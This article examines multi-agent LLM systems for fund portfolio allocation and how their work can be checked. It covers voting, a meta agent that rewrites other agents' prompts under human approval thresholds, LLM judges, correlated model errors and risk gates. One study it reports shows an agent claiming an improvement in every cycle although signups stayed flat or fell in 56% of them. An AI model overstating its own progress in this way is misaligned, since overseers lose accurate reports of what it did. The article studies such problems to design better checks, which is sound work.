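The vote changed very little, since the metrics alone would have shortlisted the same five methods, with tail risk parity third instead of fifth. This agreement is not surprising, because the agents had read the risk reports before voting, and those reports cover much of what the metrics measure. A builder who copies this design should calculate the ranking with and without the votes in every run. If the two shortlists keep matching, the fund is paying for 42 reviews that don't affect the result.

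### Why the winner received 3.1%

The final agent may pick a single portfolio or combine them in one of seven ways. In March 2026 it chose to weight each portfolio by its closeness to the average of all 21. With TE_i as the tracking error between portfolio i and that average, the usual formula is

weight_i = (1 / TE_i) / Σ (1 / TE_j), summed over all 21 portfolios

Market-cap weight was close to the average and received 11.1%, while maximum diversification, the winner, was far from it and received 3.1%. If the agent followed the formula exactly, the winner's tracking error was about 3.6 times that of market-cap weight.

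Ang and colleagues say this divergence is intentional. They describe the review as a way to remove faulty methods, make the top five revise their proposals and expose disagreements, and they treat setting the weights as a separate decision. They argue that when expected returns are hard to estimate, it is safer to stay close to what many methods agree on than to back the one the agents rate highest.

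The second part of the defence is reasonable, since averaging protects against a large error in any one method. The first part fits the published run less well. The review removed none of the 21 portfolios, and all of them kept some weight, including the adversarial one, whose maximum drawdown was 46.3%. The five methods that made the shortlist and revised their proposals together received 22.1% of the final portfolio. That is less than the 23.8% they would have received from an equal split among the 21 methods, and less than the 28.2% that the bottom five received.

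Closeness to the average also depends on which methods are on the list. The list includes inverse volatility, inverse variance and three versions of risk parity, and each near-copy pulls the average toward similar methods. The researcher agent can propose more methods, so the average may shift even if the market doesn't change.

The formula gives the least weight to the portfolios furthest from the rest, so it cancels most of what the adversarial agent is meant to contribute. Ang and colleagues also point to the adversarial portfolio's 2.7% as a sign that the final agent valued variety, but the formula gives every portfolio a positive weight.

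In this run the vote had almost no influence on the weights, but a board member who reads that 21 agents reviewed and voted on the portfolio could easily conclude that the vote determined it. If the final agent had set weights in proportion to the composite scores, maximum diversification would have received about 9.5%, and the agent might choose a rule of that kind in its next run. A fund that wants predictable behaviour could write the combination rule into the policy statement and require a person's approval to change it.

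### What the policy statement forbids and what it lets through

The final portfolio held 44.9% in shares, 41.7% in bonds, 8.1% in cash and 5.1% in property trusts, gold and commodities. The shares accounted for about 83% of its risk. The expected return was 6.87% a year and the expected volatility 7.54%.

Ang and colleagues treat two parts of the policy statement as hard constraints that the final agent may not breach: the list of permitted assets and the 6% cap on tracking error. The tracking error in this run was 2.41%, far below the limit, so the run did not test the cap.

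The targets for return, volatility and drawdown are soft. The agents may miss a target if they think doing so better serves the fund's overall objective, but they must flag and explain each miss in the memo to the board. Volatility was 7.54%, below the target band of 8% to 12%. The risk agent flagged this, and the final agent accepted it as a deliberate choice late in the economic cycle. That seems sensible, because buying riskier assets only to reach 8% would not serve the fund's objective.

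The treatment of drawdown is harder to accept. In a simulation with fixed weights from 1996 to 2026, the portfolio fell by as much as 25.6%, slightly more than the 25% in the statement. The excess is trivial here, but no hard constraint would have prevented a much larger loss. Tracking error measures distance from the benchmark, which itself fell by 34.3% in the same simulation. A portfolio identical to the benchmark would have had the same loss and still met both hard constraints, with a tracking error of zero. A fund that cares most about large losses should make the drawdown limit a hard constraint too. Nobody can guarantee that future drawdowns will stay within the limit, but software can reject any allocation whose simulated drawdown exceeds it.

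Ang and colleagues say that funds need no new governance infrastructure, because institutional investors must already have a policy statement. But Ang and colleagues still had to classify each bound as hard or soft, which a statement written for people can leave to judgment. They also rely on agents to enforce the bounds, with the risk agent checking compliance and the final agent instructed to comply. A short program that recalculates the tracking error and rejects any portfolio above 6% would enforce the cap even if both agents made a mistake.

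The memo then goes to an investment committee, which can approve or reject each deviation. This protects the fund only if the members examine the reasons before deciding.

### An agent that rewrites the others

After each rebalancing period, when the fund has brought its holdings back to their target weights, a "meta agent" compares past forecasts with what happened over the previous three years. It measures how often the macro agent classified the economy correctly, how well the asset-class agents ranked the returns, and how large each method's errors were. It then looks for systematic weaknesses, tests possible improvements and edits the other agents' prompts and Python code. For example, if one method regularly overestimates share returns late in the economic cycle, the meta agent can reduce the confidence the system places in it.

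A person must approve changes above a "materiality threshold". The system makes smaller changes by itself. It logs every change with the evidence and reasoning for it. It can edit only files on a declared list, which excludes the policy statement and any file with instructions on complying with it.

Ang and colleagues do not say how they measure materiality. CFA Institute cites research on "prompt drift", in which small edits to instructions cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour, so counting the edited words would be a poor measure. It would be better to run the old and new versions several times on the same inputs and compare the final portfolio weights, since a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

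Small changes can also add up. If a person must approve any edit that moves an asset class by at least one percentage point, four quarterly edits of 0.9 points in the same direction would still move it by 3.6 points in a year without anyone's approval. The threshold should therefore also apply to the total change since a person last approved the system.

The published return estimates for shares look three years ahead, so a three-year record contains only one complete, non-overlapping outcome for each class. With so little data, the meta agent could easily mistake bad luck for a bad method. Ang and colleagues accept that it will take a long time to find out whether the agent's changes help.

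Protecting the policy statement keeps the meta agent from moving the limits but still leaves it a lot of freedom within them. It may edit files such as the judging instructions that helped lower the estimate for US growth shares by two percentage points.

### How TradingAgents and FinCon settle disagreements

In the trading team of Xiao and colleagues, bullish and bearish researchers debate for a set number of rounds, and a facilitator agent decides which view prevailed and records it for the agents that follow. The risk team then discusses the trader's plan from risk-seeking, neutral and cautious positions, and the fund-manager agent makes the final adjustment. Picking a winner produces a clear decision about one stock, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the facilitator. The allocation team instead averages 21 portfolios, none of which receives more than 11.1% of the weight.

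Xiao and colleagues had the agents exchange structured reports and use free conversation only in debates, because details tend to get lost in long chains of messages. Each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools, and the high cost limited their backtest to the first three months of 2024. The Sharpe ratios for the three stocks they reported were 5.60, 6.39 and 8.21. They consider anything above 3 excellent and say the results exceeded the range they expected, which they attribute to a period with few setbacks. Results for three stocks over three months are very little evidence of how the agents would do in a falling market.

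*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses seven types of analyst agents, each working with one kind of source, such as news, company filings or recordings of calls with investors. Unlike designs in which agents debate or vote, it leaves every decision to a manager agent. This requires fewer messages, but the manager gets no second opinion from another decision-maker.

For a portfolio, the manager decides only whether to buy, sell or hold each stock. An optimization program then finds the weights w that maximise

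w·μ − w·Σw

where μ contains the expected returns and Σ describes how the stocks vary together. A "buy" restricts the stock's weight to between 0 and 1, a "sell" to between −1 and 0, and a "hold" sets it to 0. The language model chooses the direction and ordinary software chooses the size, which makes it easier to find out which of the two caused a loss.

FinCon's daily risk alert uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 1% of daily results. When this figure drops suddenly, the manager takes a cautious stance for the day. The worst 1% of a trading year is only two or three days, so the alert depends on very few observations. The alert changes what the manager reads but does not cap the size of a loss.

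Like the allocation system, FinCon rewrites its agents' prompts in response to results. It compares a more profitable training run with a less profitable one, has a language model explain the difference, and passes the lesson to the manager and the relevant analysts. Yu and colleagues restrict this rewriting to training, so a tester can examine the prompts that will be used afterwards. This is much harder if a meta agent edits the prompts after every rebalancing.

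### Removing one agent at a time

None of these designs shows by itself whether every role is useful. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents that trade the 100 largest Japanese stocks. Four analysts cover price patterns, financial figures, company reports and news. A sector agent adjusts their scores, a macro agent assesses the economy, and a portfolio manager gives each stock a final score from 0 to 100. Each month the system buys the highest-scoring stocks and bets against an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones. The backtest covered September 2023 to November 2025 and used GPT-4o, whose training data ends no later than August 2023, according to the researchers.

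The main question was how detailed the agents' tasks should be. In the coarse version, the price agent received a year of daily prices and the financial agent received raw items from company accounts. In the fine version, both agents received standard indicators that software had calculated, such as momentum, profit margins and debt ratios. Across 50 trials of each version, the fine version had a higher median Sharpe ratio at four of five portfolio sizes. With 50 stocks, its median was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the coarse version. With ten stocks, there was no significant difference.

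The fine version gives the agents more specific tasks but also moves calculations from the language model to ordinary software. Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet attribute the gain to the division of tasks itself. In either case, a builder would do well to calculate the indicators in code and have the agent interpret them.

They then removed one agent at a time. The table shows how this changed the median Sharpe ratio of the 50-stock portfolio.

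| Agent removed | Fine version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Price patterns | −0.66 | +0.40 |
| Financial figures | +0.20 | +0.34 |
| Company reports | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| News | +0.25 | −0.57 |
| Macro | +0.16 | +0.41 |

In the fine version, removing any one of four of these five agents improved the team's performance. Removing the fifth, the price agent, hurt performance at every portfolio size except the smallest. In the coarse version, removing the price agent improved performance in the larger portfolios, and the news agent was the valuable one. An agent's usefulness evidently depends on its inputs and on how the rest of the team uses its work, so a role that helped in one system may be harmful in another.

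All the trials cover the same 27 months of prices, so the statistical tests measure only how much the model's answers vary, and cannot show whether the result would hold in other months. Using this period's results to decide to drop the four agents, and then quoting the higher Sharpe ratio from the same period, would be selecting with hindsight. An agent may also be worth keeping because it prevents rare disasters, and a backtest over a period without one would not show that benefit.

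The method is quick and easy to copy. A run of the allocation system takes minutes, so its builders could repeat the March 2026 run, leaving out a different agent each time, and record how the final weights change. An agent whose absence does not change the weights is a candidate for removal, unless its job is to stop something that did not occur in the test.

### A thousand agents with two roles

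Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents for proving Fermat's Last Theorem had only two roles, lead and helper. Martin explains that the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and that helpers were to ask the lead when a task was unclear. Helpers did not need a speciality because any of them could pick up any unproved statement.

The team also needed no vote, since a grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to a shared collection of files. The allocation team has no such check, because no program can establish in March 2026 that one portfolio is better than another. It relies instead on reviews and votes, which are much weaker evidence than an accepted proof.

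Most of the difficulties were in coordination and computing. In an earlier project that led to a proof in September 2026, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. A platform that linked every statement to the smaller statements it depended on solved this. The November team managed with the simpler database and used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier project. When its agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

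People kept control of the goal in both projects. Anthropic reports that in the September run, people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote the intermediate statements. In November, people supplied all 60 statements. This control matters because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong thing if the statement does not express what people meant. Similarly, the allocation agents can comply fully with a policy statement that omits the loss its writers most wanted to avoid.

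## Making the agents check their own work

Because no proof checker exists for portfolios, a fund has to combine several weaker checks. These differ mainly in what the checker shares with the agent it checks: the conversation, the model, or the information about the world. A checker that shares more with the agent is more likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Five checks, from least to most independent

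The simplest option is to have an agent reread its own work. If the analyst agent's memo puts revenue growth at 12% in the summary and 2% in the table below it, the agent has a good chance of spotting the contradiction, because both figures are in the memo. It is much less likely to notice that it read thousands as millions, because it will probably misread the column heading again.

Other agents in the team can criticise or debate the work, which helps most when they have read something the author has not. A risk agent that knows the fund already owns shares in two banks can object to buying a third, but one that has only the analyst's summary cannot contradict a wrong figure in it. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) found that adding a risk-manager agent after the trader did not consistently improve returns or drawdown in a backtest on three technology stocks, and they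 removed it. An objection is also useful only if it changes the order, and agents sometimes state a risk and then ignore it.

A separate LLM judge takes no part in the work and starts with a fresh conversation. If it receives both the memo and the company's filing, it can flag that the filing does not support the memo's claim of falling debt. But it can check claims only against the text it receives, so it cannot verify the trader agent's statement that the broker has filled an order.

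Code can recalculate anything that has a formula. For example, it can multiply 200 shares by $50 and compare the resulting $10,000 with the fund's $100,000, and it will get the same answer however persuasive the memo is. But it doesn't check whether its inputs are right, so if the analyst looked up the price of the wrong company, the code will do the multiplication correctly and miss the error.

The most independent check is to measure what happened. The broker's records show which shares the fund holds and what it paid, so they reveal any trade the agents reported but never made. Profit is a much slower measure. Suppose new instructions for the analyst add two percentage points a year to the fund's return, and the yearly difference in return between the old and new portfolios has a standard deviation of four points. It would take (2 × 4 / 2)² = 16 years for the average gain to reach two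 standard errors.

When agents reread their work, criticize each other's work or use an LLM as a judge, the system is evaluating itself, because the verdict comes from within it. Recalculating results and measuring outcomes are outside checks, provided that the agents cannot edit the code that does the recalculation or the records of the outcomes.

### The same agent under three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the evaluator that decided whether to keep its work. The agent edited a small website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated the number of signups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent ran in a container with no network route to the simulator,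 and the researchers tested this isolation before every run.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the program undid rejected ones. The three evaluators worked as follows:

- The self-report evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why the edit would help.
- The LLM judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions.
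- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator counted more signups than before.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

The table converts the published rates into counts. Signups are averages over three runs, starting from 33.3.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements rejected | Peak signups | Final signups |
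|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| LLM judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One of the self-report runs illustrates the problem. The agent first removed two steps from the signup process, then rewrote the page with a clear headline and button, then removed a verification step. Signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial, all standard advice. Each addition lowered signups slightly, and the run ended at 91 signups with six recorded improvements.

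The judge was stricter but not much more accurate. It accepted one redesign as clean and likely to reduce friction, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but not how much that size mattered to visitors.

Park and Choi tested whether the judge was simply a poor one by giving it a second task, in which success was visible in the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the judge accepted no useless changes and matched the outside evaluator. Half of the changes that the self-report evaluator accepted were still useless, because it never compared the agent's claims with the requirements.

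They also tested whether the outside evaluator had helped by giving the agent useful numbers. In three more runs, the evaluator returned only "accepted" or "rejected", and the final result averaged 110.0 signups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from blocking bad changes.

This small pilot used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task. The judge's 44% is four changes out of nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would have accepted at least five of the eight improvements about a third of the time. The sample is too small to show that the judge did better than chance on this task, let alone how much worse it was than the outside evaluator.

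The outside evaluator's score is perfect by definition, because it accepted changes using the same count the researchers used to grade it. The researchers also changed their main measure after registering the experiment. The registered measure counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. All three evaluators score 0% on it, because every bad change that the self-report evaluator and the judge accepted had lowered signups. The new measure makes more sense, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but results on a measure chosen after registration are weaker evidence. Park and Choi disclose the change and report both versions.

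The size of the gap also depends on the simulator. Its designers decided that a heavier page loses visitors and that testimonials have no benefit of their own. A simulator that rewarded testimonials would have made the agent and the judge look better. Park and Choi reply that, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to help or do harm when tested on real websites. Those reports support the direction of the result but not its size.

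The measured outcome is also not always the right goal. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted seven more signups. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified signups, and many owners of real websites would agree. A fund that accepted every change that raised this month's profit would have the same problem, because taking more risk often raises short-term profit.

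### Do models favour their own answers?

A common explanation for lenient self-evaluation is that models prefer their own writing. The dispute over this explanation goes back to 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own summaries and tended to rate them above others. Models that were better at recognising their own work favoured it more.

A model that writes the best answers should prefer them, so a preference for its own answers is not necessarily bias. Later researchers therefore used questions with known answers and counted only the cases in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias, because a judge that got a question wrong is probably unsure of the topic and might have chosen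 a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

Their control keeps the question, the judge and the right answer the same, and replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. The bias is the difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers almost as often, a self-preference of only 0.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and other models' about 43% of the time, a self-preference of 19.3 points.

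Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, on 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the old method measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the news-summary tests that had started the dispute, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had self-preference scores 18 to 23 points below zero, meaning that they chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. This result depends on the judgment of GPT-5, which decided which summaries were inferior.

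Some models differed greatly from the average. On mathematics problems, the average reduction was almost 99%, but that includes reductions of more than 100% from models whose preference turned negative. The large Qwen model still had a preference of 20 points on mathematics, though this was measured on only 20 problems. On the knowledge questions, seven of eleven models kept a statistically significant preference. The remaining bias was often greatest in the larger models. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

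Several other tests from 2026 found little or no self-preference. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault offered models corrections to drafts after a program had confirmed that each correction fixed an error. Models rejected 15.3% of these corrections when they had written the draft and 20.4% when they had not. With 85 drafts, the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier verdicts, some labelled as its own and some as another model's, and the label changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

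Some judges even favour other models' work over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers of about the same quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the others' and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for answers by other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Two other language models decided which answers were of equal quality, so part of the apparent bias may be a difference in how they and the judge assess quality.

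*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten more recent judges, which also differed in whether they favored their own work. GPT-5.5 gave its own work an average score of 5.78 and other models' work 4.92, while Grok 4.3 scored its own work lower than other models' work. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, found a self-preference in medical evaluation that persisted after accounting for the order of the answers and for judges that give everyone high scores. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to remove it.

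Together, the tests suggest that some judges show self-preference while others show none or the reverse, and that the early measurements greatly overstated it. A builder can run the swap control on the judge the fund intends to use, with a few hundred questions whose answers are known.

Order and length can have larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. But swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 57% after the researchers equalised the lengths. Allowing the answer "equal" and having the judge reflect on each criterion separately reduced the disagreement between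 the two orders by 44% to 65%. A fund that uses a judge to compare two investment memos should therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as no verdict.

### Errors that the checker shares

A judge with no preference for its own work will still miss the errors it would have made itself. Suppose the analyst agent gets 100 of 1,000 figures wrong. A judge that misses 20% of errors, regardless of how they arose, leaves 20 wrong figures, or 2% of the total.

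Now suppose the checker is a copy of the analyst's model, and that every copy misses the same half of the errors, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of table. The copy catches 80% of the other half, which leaves

10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6%

A second copy again catches 80% of what it is able to see:

10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 5.2%

The second copy costs as much as the first and removes only eight more errors per 1,000 figures. More copies can never bring the error rate below 5%. A much weaker checker that misses 40% of errors, but does so independently, brings the rate down to 4% by itself. If the fund adds it after the first copy, the rate falls to 2.4%.

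In this calculation, each copy rejects every error it can recognise and shows no favouritism. The 5% remains because all the copies fail on the same figures.

Using a model from another company should make the errors more independent, but by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that this research covered more than 350 models, which on some benchmarks agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two mistaken models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time.

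The overlap can be greater in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Forecasting is closer to a fund's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. It gives the usual range among human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is approximate. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

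Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates accuracy from overlap. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore stop more false claims than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

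Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of this size in 15 models with downloadable weights. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The models judged fixed claims, and the overlap may be larger when they judge each other's work.

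The same researchers describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A fund could ask two models, in separate conversations, whether a company's debt is higher than last year and whether it is not higher. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they have made a shared error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in ten and also accept the true one in six of those ten. The check finds those six but misses the other four, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. The method therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, which can be close to zero for models that are consistent but wrong.

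### How many opinions a panel contains

A panel of judges from several companies looks like a natural remedy. To measure how much information such a panel contains, Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

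where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Five judges already provide about 90% of that.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors. An "error" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some errors are matters of interpretation. But on another benchmark, where the judges chose the better of two responses and the answers were fixed, the nine judges were still worth only two independent votes.

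The whole panel scored 72.0% on the main test, against 71.8% for its best member, and scored lower than its best member on the other three tests. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But to pick the best model, a fund needs test questions with known answers from its own line of work. Without them, a panel at least protects the fund against choosing a bad judge.

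A panel is sometimes more accurate than any of its members, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 combinations of models and prompts checked labels for products in online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The allocation team's vote also had 21 voters, and if their errors were as strongly correlated, their votes were worth no more than two or three independent ones.

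### Debates and second readers

Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reviews several systems in which AI judges debate before giving a verdict. In one, a critic acts as prosecutor and a defender answers it. In another, ChatEval, debate improved the correlation with human ratings by about 10% to 16% over a single judge. The gain shrank when all the agents were assigned the same perspective.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern the quality of summaries and conversations, where human opinion is the standard. Debate may bring results closer to human opinion without correcting a misread debt figure. In the finance experiments by Kim and colleagues, most of the teams' gain came from agents working separately rather than from debate. Evidence is still missing that debate alone finds errors shared by all the participants.

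In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which a second model reads the first one's reasoning and gives the final answer. They added misleading cues to exam questions, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B or that experts recommended it. Qwen2.5-72B alone answered 80.5% of these questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with GPT-4o as the second model, and to 88.4% with a different second model for each type of cue. Matching the second model to the cue requires knowing in advance which cue is present, and this information would usually be unavailable in a live system.

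Kimi-K2.5 was the best model, but it was not the best at answering after reading another model's reasoning. On questions with the remark about the majority, it was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone and only 40.0% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. On questions with the remark about experts, its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 50.0%. Qwen's wrong arguments apparently persuaded it on questions it would have answered correctly alone. A builder could have the second model write down its own answer before it sees the first model's reasoning, and escalate the case to a person if the two answers differ. Wang and colleagues did not test that sequence, but their results for the models working alone suggest it would preserve correct answers that were lost when the second model read the first one's reasoning.

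In Li and colleagues' trading system, several models separately collect information on a company's accounts, market, news and sentiment. A scoring step keeps the claims they agree on and discards or discounts the rest. In backtests on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia, this filter made decisions more stable and improved the balance between return and risk. It should work well against a figure that one model has invented, since another model is unlikely to invent the same one. But it can do harm when all the models have found the same false report online, because their agreement raises its score. The system also computes price trends, volatility and drawdown in ordinary code, so those numbers don't depend on what the models agree on.

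## Testing the system before it acts

Before a fund lets its agents place orders without approval, it needs evidence of how often they fail and how much a failure costs. It can gather this evidence in five stages, moving from cheap tests of single parts to trades with real money:

1. A component test gives one agent or tool cases with known answers. The risk agent, for example, might read 100 invented proposals, 20 of which break a limit.
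2. A replay puts the team, or a changed version of it, through recorded cases and compares its actions with the recorded ones.
3. A backtest has the team trade a continuous stretch of past prices, so that each decision changes the portfolio it starts from next time.
4. In shadow running, the team works on live data and writes orders, but the software stores them and sends nothing to the broker.
5. A small live trial uses real money, in an amount the fund can afford to lose.

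A system that passes one stage of testing can easily fail the next. If three agents are each right in 95% of component tests and their errors are independent, a chain of all three is right only 86% of the time. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on financial tasks in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* and found that scores fell by 15.4 (apparently points out of 100) from single modules to full chains of execution. Component tests also start from clean inputs, so they do not show how an agent handles another agent's mistakes.

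At each stage the tester can look at more or less of what happened. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of evidence, which the table applies to the small fund.

| Level | What the tester examines | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The request and the final order | The order names the wrong company |
| Grey-box | Also the retrieved documents, tool summaries and escalation logs | A sensible order rests on last year's report |
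| White-box | The full trace | The trader agent sent the order twice after a time-out |
| Ablation and replay | The same case with one part changed | The document search, not the model, caused the wrong figure |

Payzun and colleagues want testers to rely more on the middle two levels when an agent can change more outside the test. They base this on experience validating such systems in financial institutions and do not measure how many faults each level catches.

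### What a replay can settle

Suppose the fund has months of logs and wants to know what a stricter safety rule would have done. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out when old logs are enough to tell. In their system, a second model scores the risk of each action, and a gate stops any action that scores above a threshold. The tester applies the new threshold to each recorded run, up to the first step where it would have changed the gate's decision. If there is no such step, the recorded outcome still holds.

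If a run has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a gate with a threshold of 0.94 stops it before the third action. The gate would therefore prevent harm from the fourth action but not from the second. A log that records only that the run did harm can't be used to tell whether the gate would have prevented it, however many runs the log contains. In one test, leaving out when the harm occurred raised the lowest provable upper limit on the rate of harm with the gate in place by up to 2.5 times.

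A gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to test, because logs don't include what the agent would have tried next. In an experiment with an agent that ran computer commands, 7,200 recorded runs were not enough to determine whether either of two such gates was acceptable. The researchers then restarted only the blocked runs, using saved copies of the agent's working environment. They reached the same decisions as they would have from a live test, but with about half as many agent calls, not counting those already in the log. A fund that wants this option must save the portfolio, messages and market data at each step, before it knows which change it will want to test.

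One replay per case is not enough. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found that models chose different trades on identical market data even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. They suggest having the model write the strategy as code, which then trades the same way every time. This suits a strategy based on prices but helps little when the system must read a new legal paragraph each morning.

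### How a backtest becomes contaminated

A model whose training data covers the 2022 stock market may trade well in a test on that year from memory, which won't help it predict next month's prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this memory by asking models how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without giving them any data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

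The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it remembers. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) quotes a typical prompt, which tells the agent to decide only on the data provided and use no knowledge of later events. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites earlier research on company earnings calls, which found that such instructions do not completely remove the problem.

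Hiding names and dates goes further. The benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) has four versions of each test: one with real names and dates, one that hides the stock names, one that hides the dates, and one that hides both. Comparing an agent's results across the versions helps show which detail triggers its memory. The tools have to mask these details too, so when an agent asks for the price of "stock 7", the software looks up the real company and puts the alias back before returning the answer.

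Masking helps only partly, because the system can still recognize the period from the prices. In early 2020, the S&P 500 fund SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and reached a new high by August, and few other periods look like that. Masking also removes information that an analyst needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study of earnings calls in which the information lost was usually greater than the bias removed.

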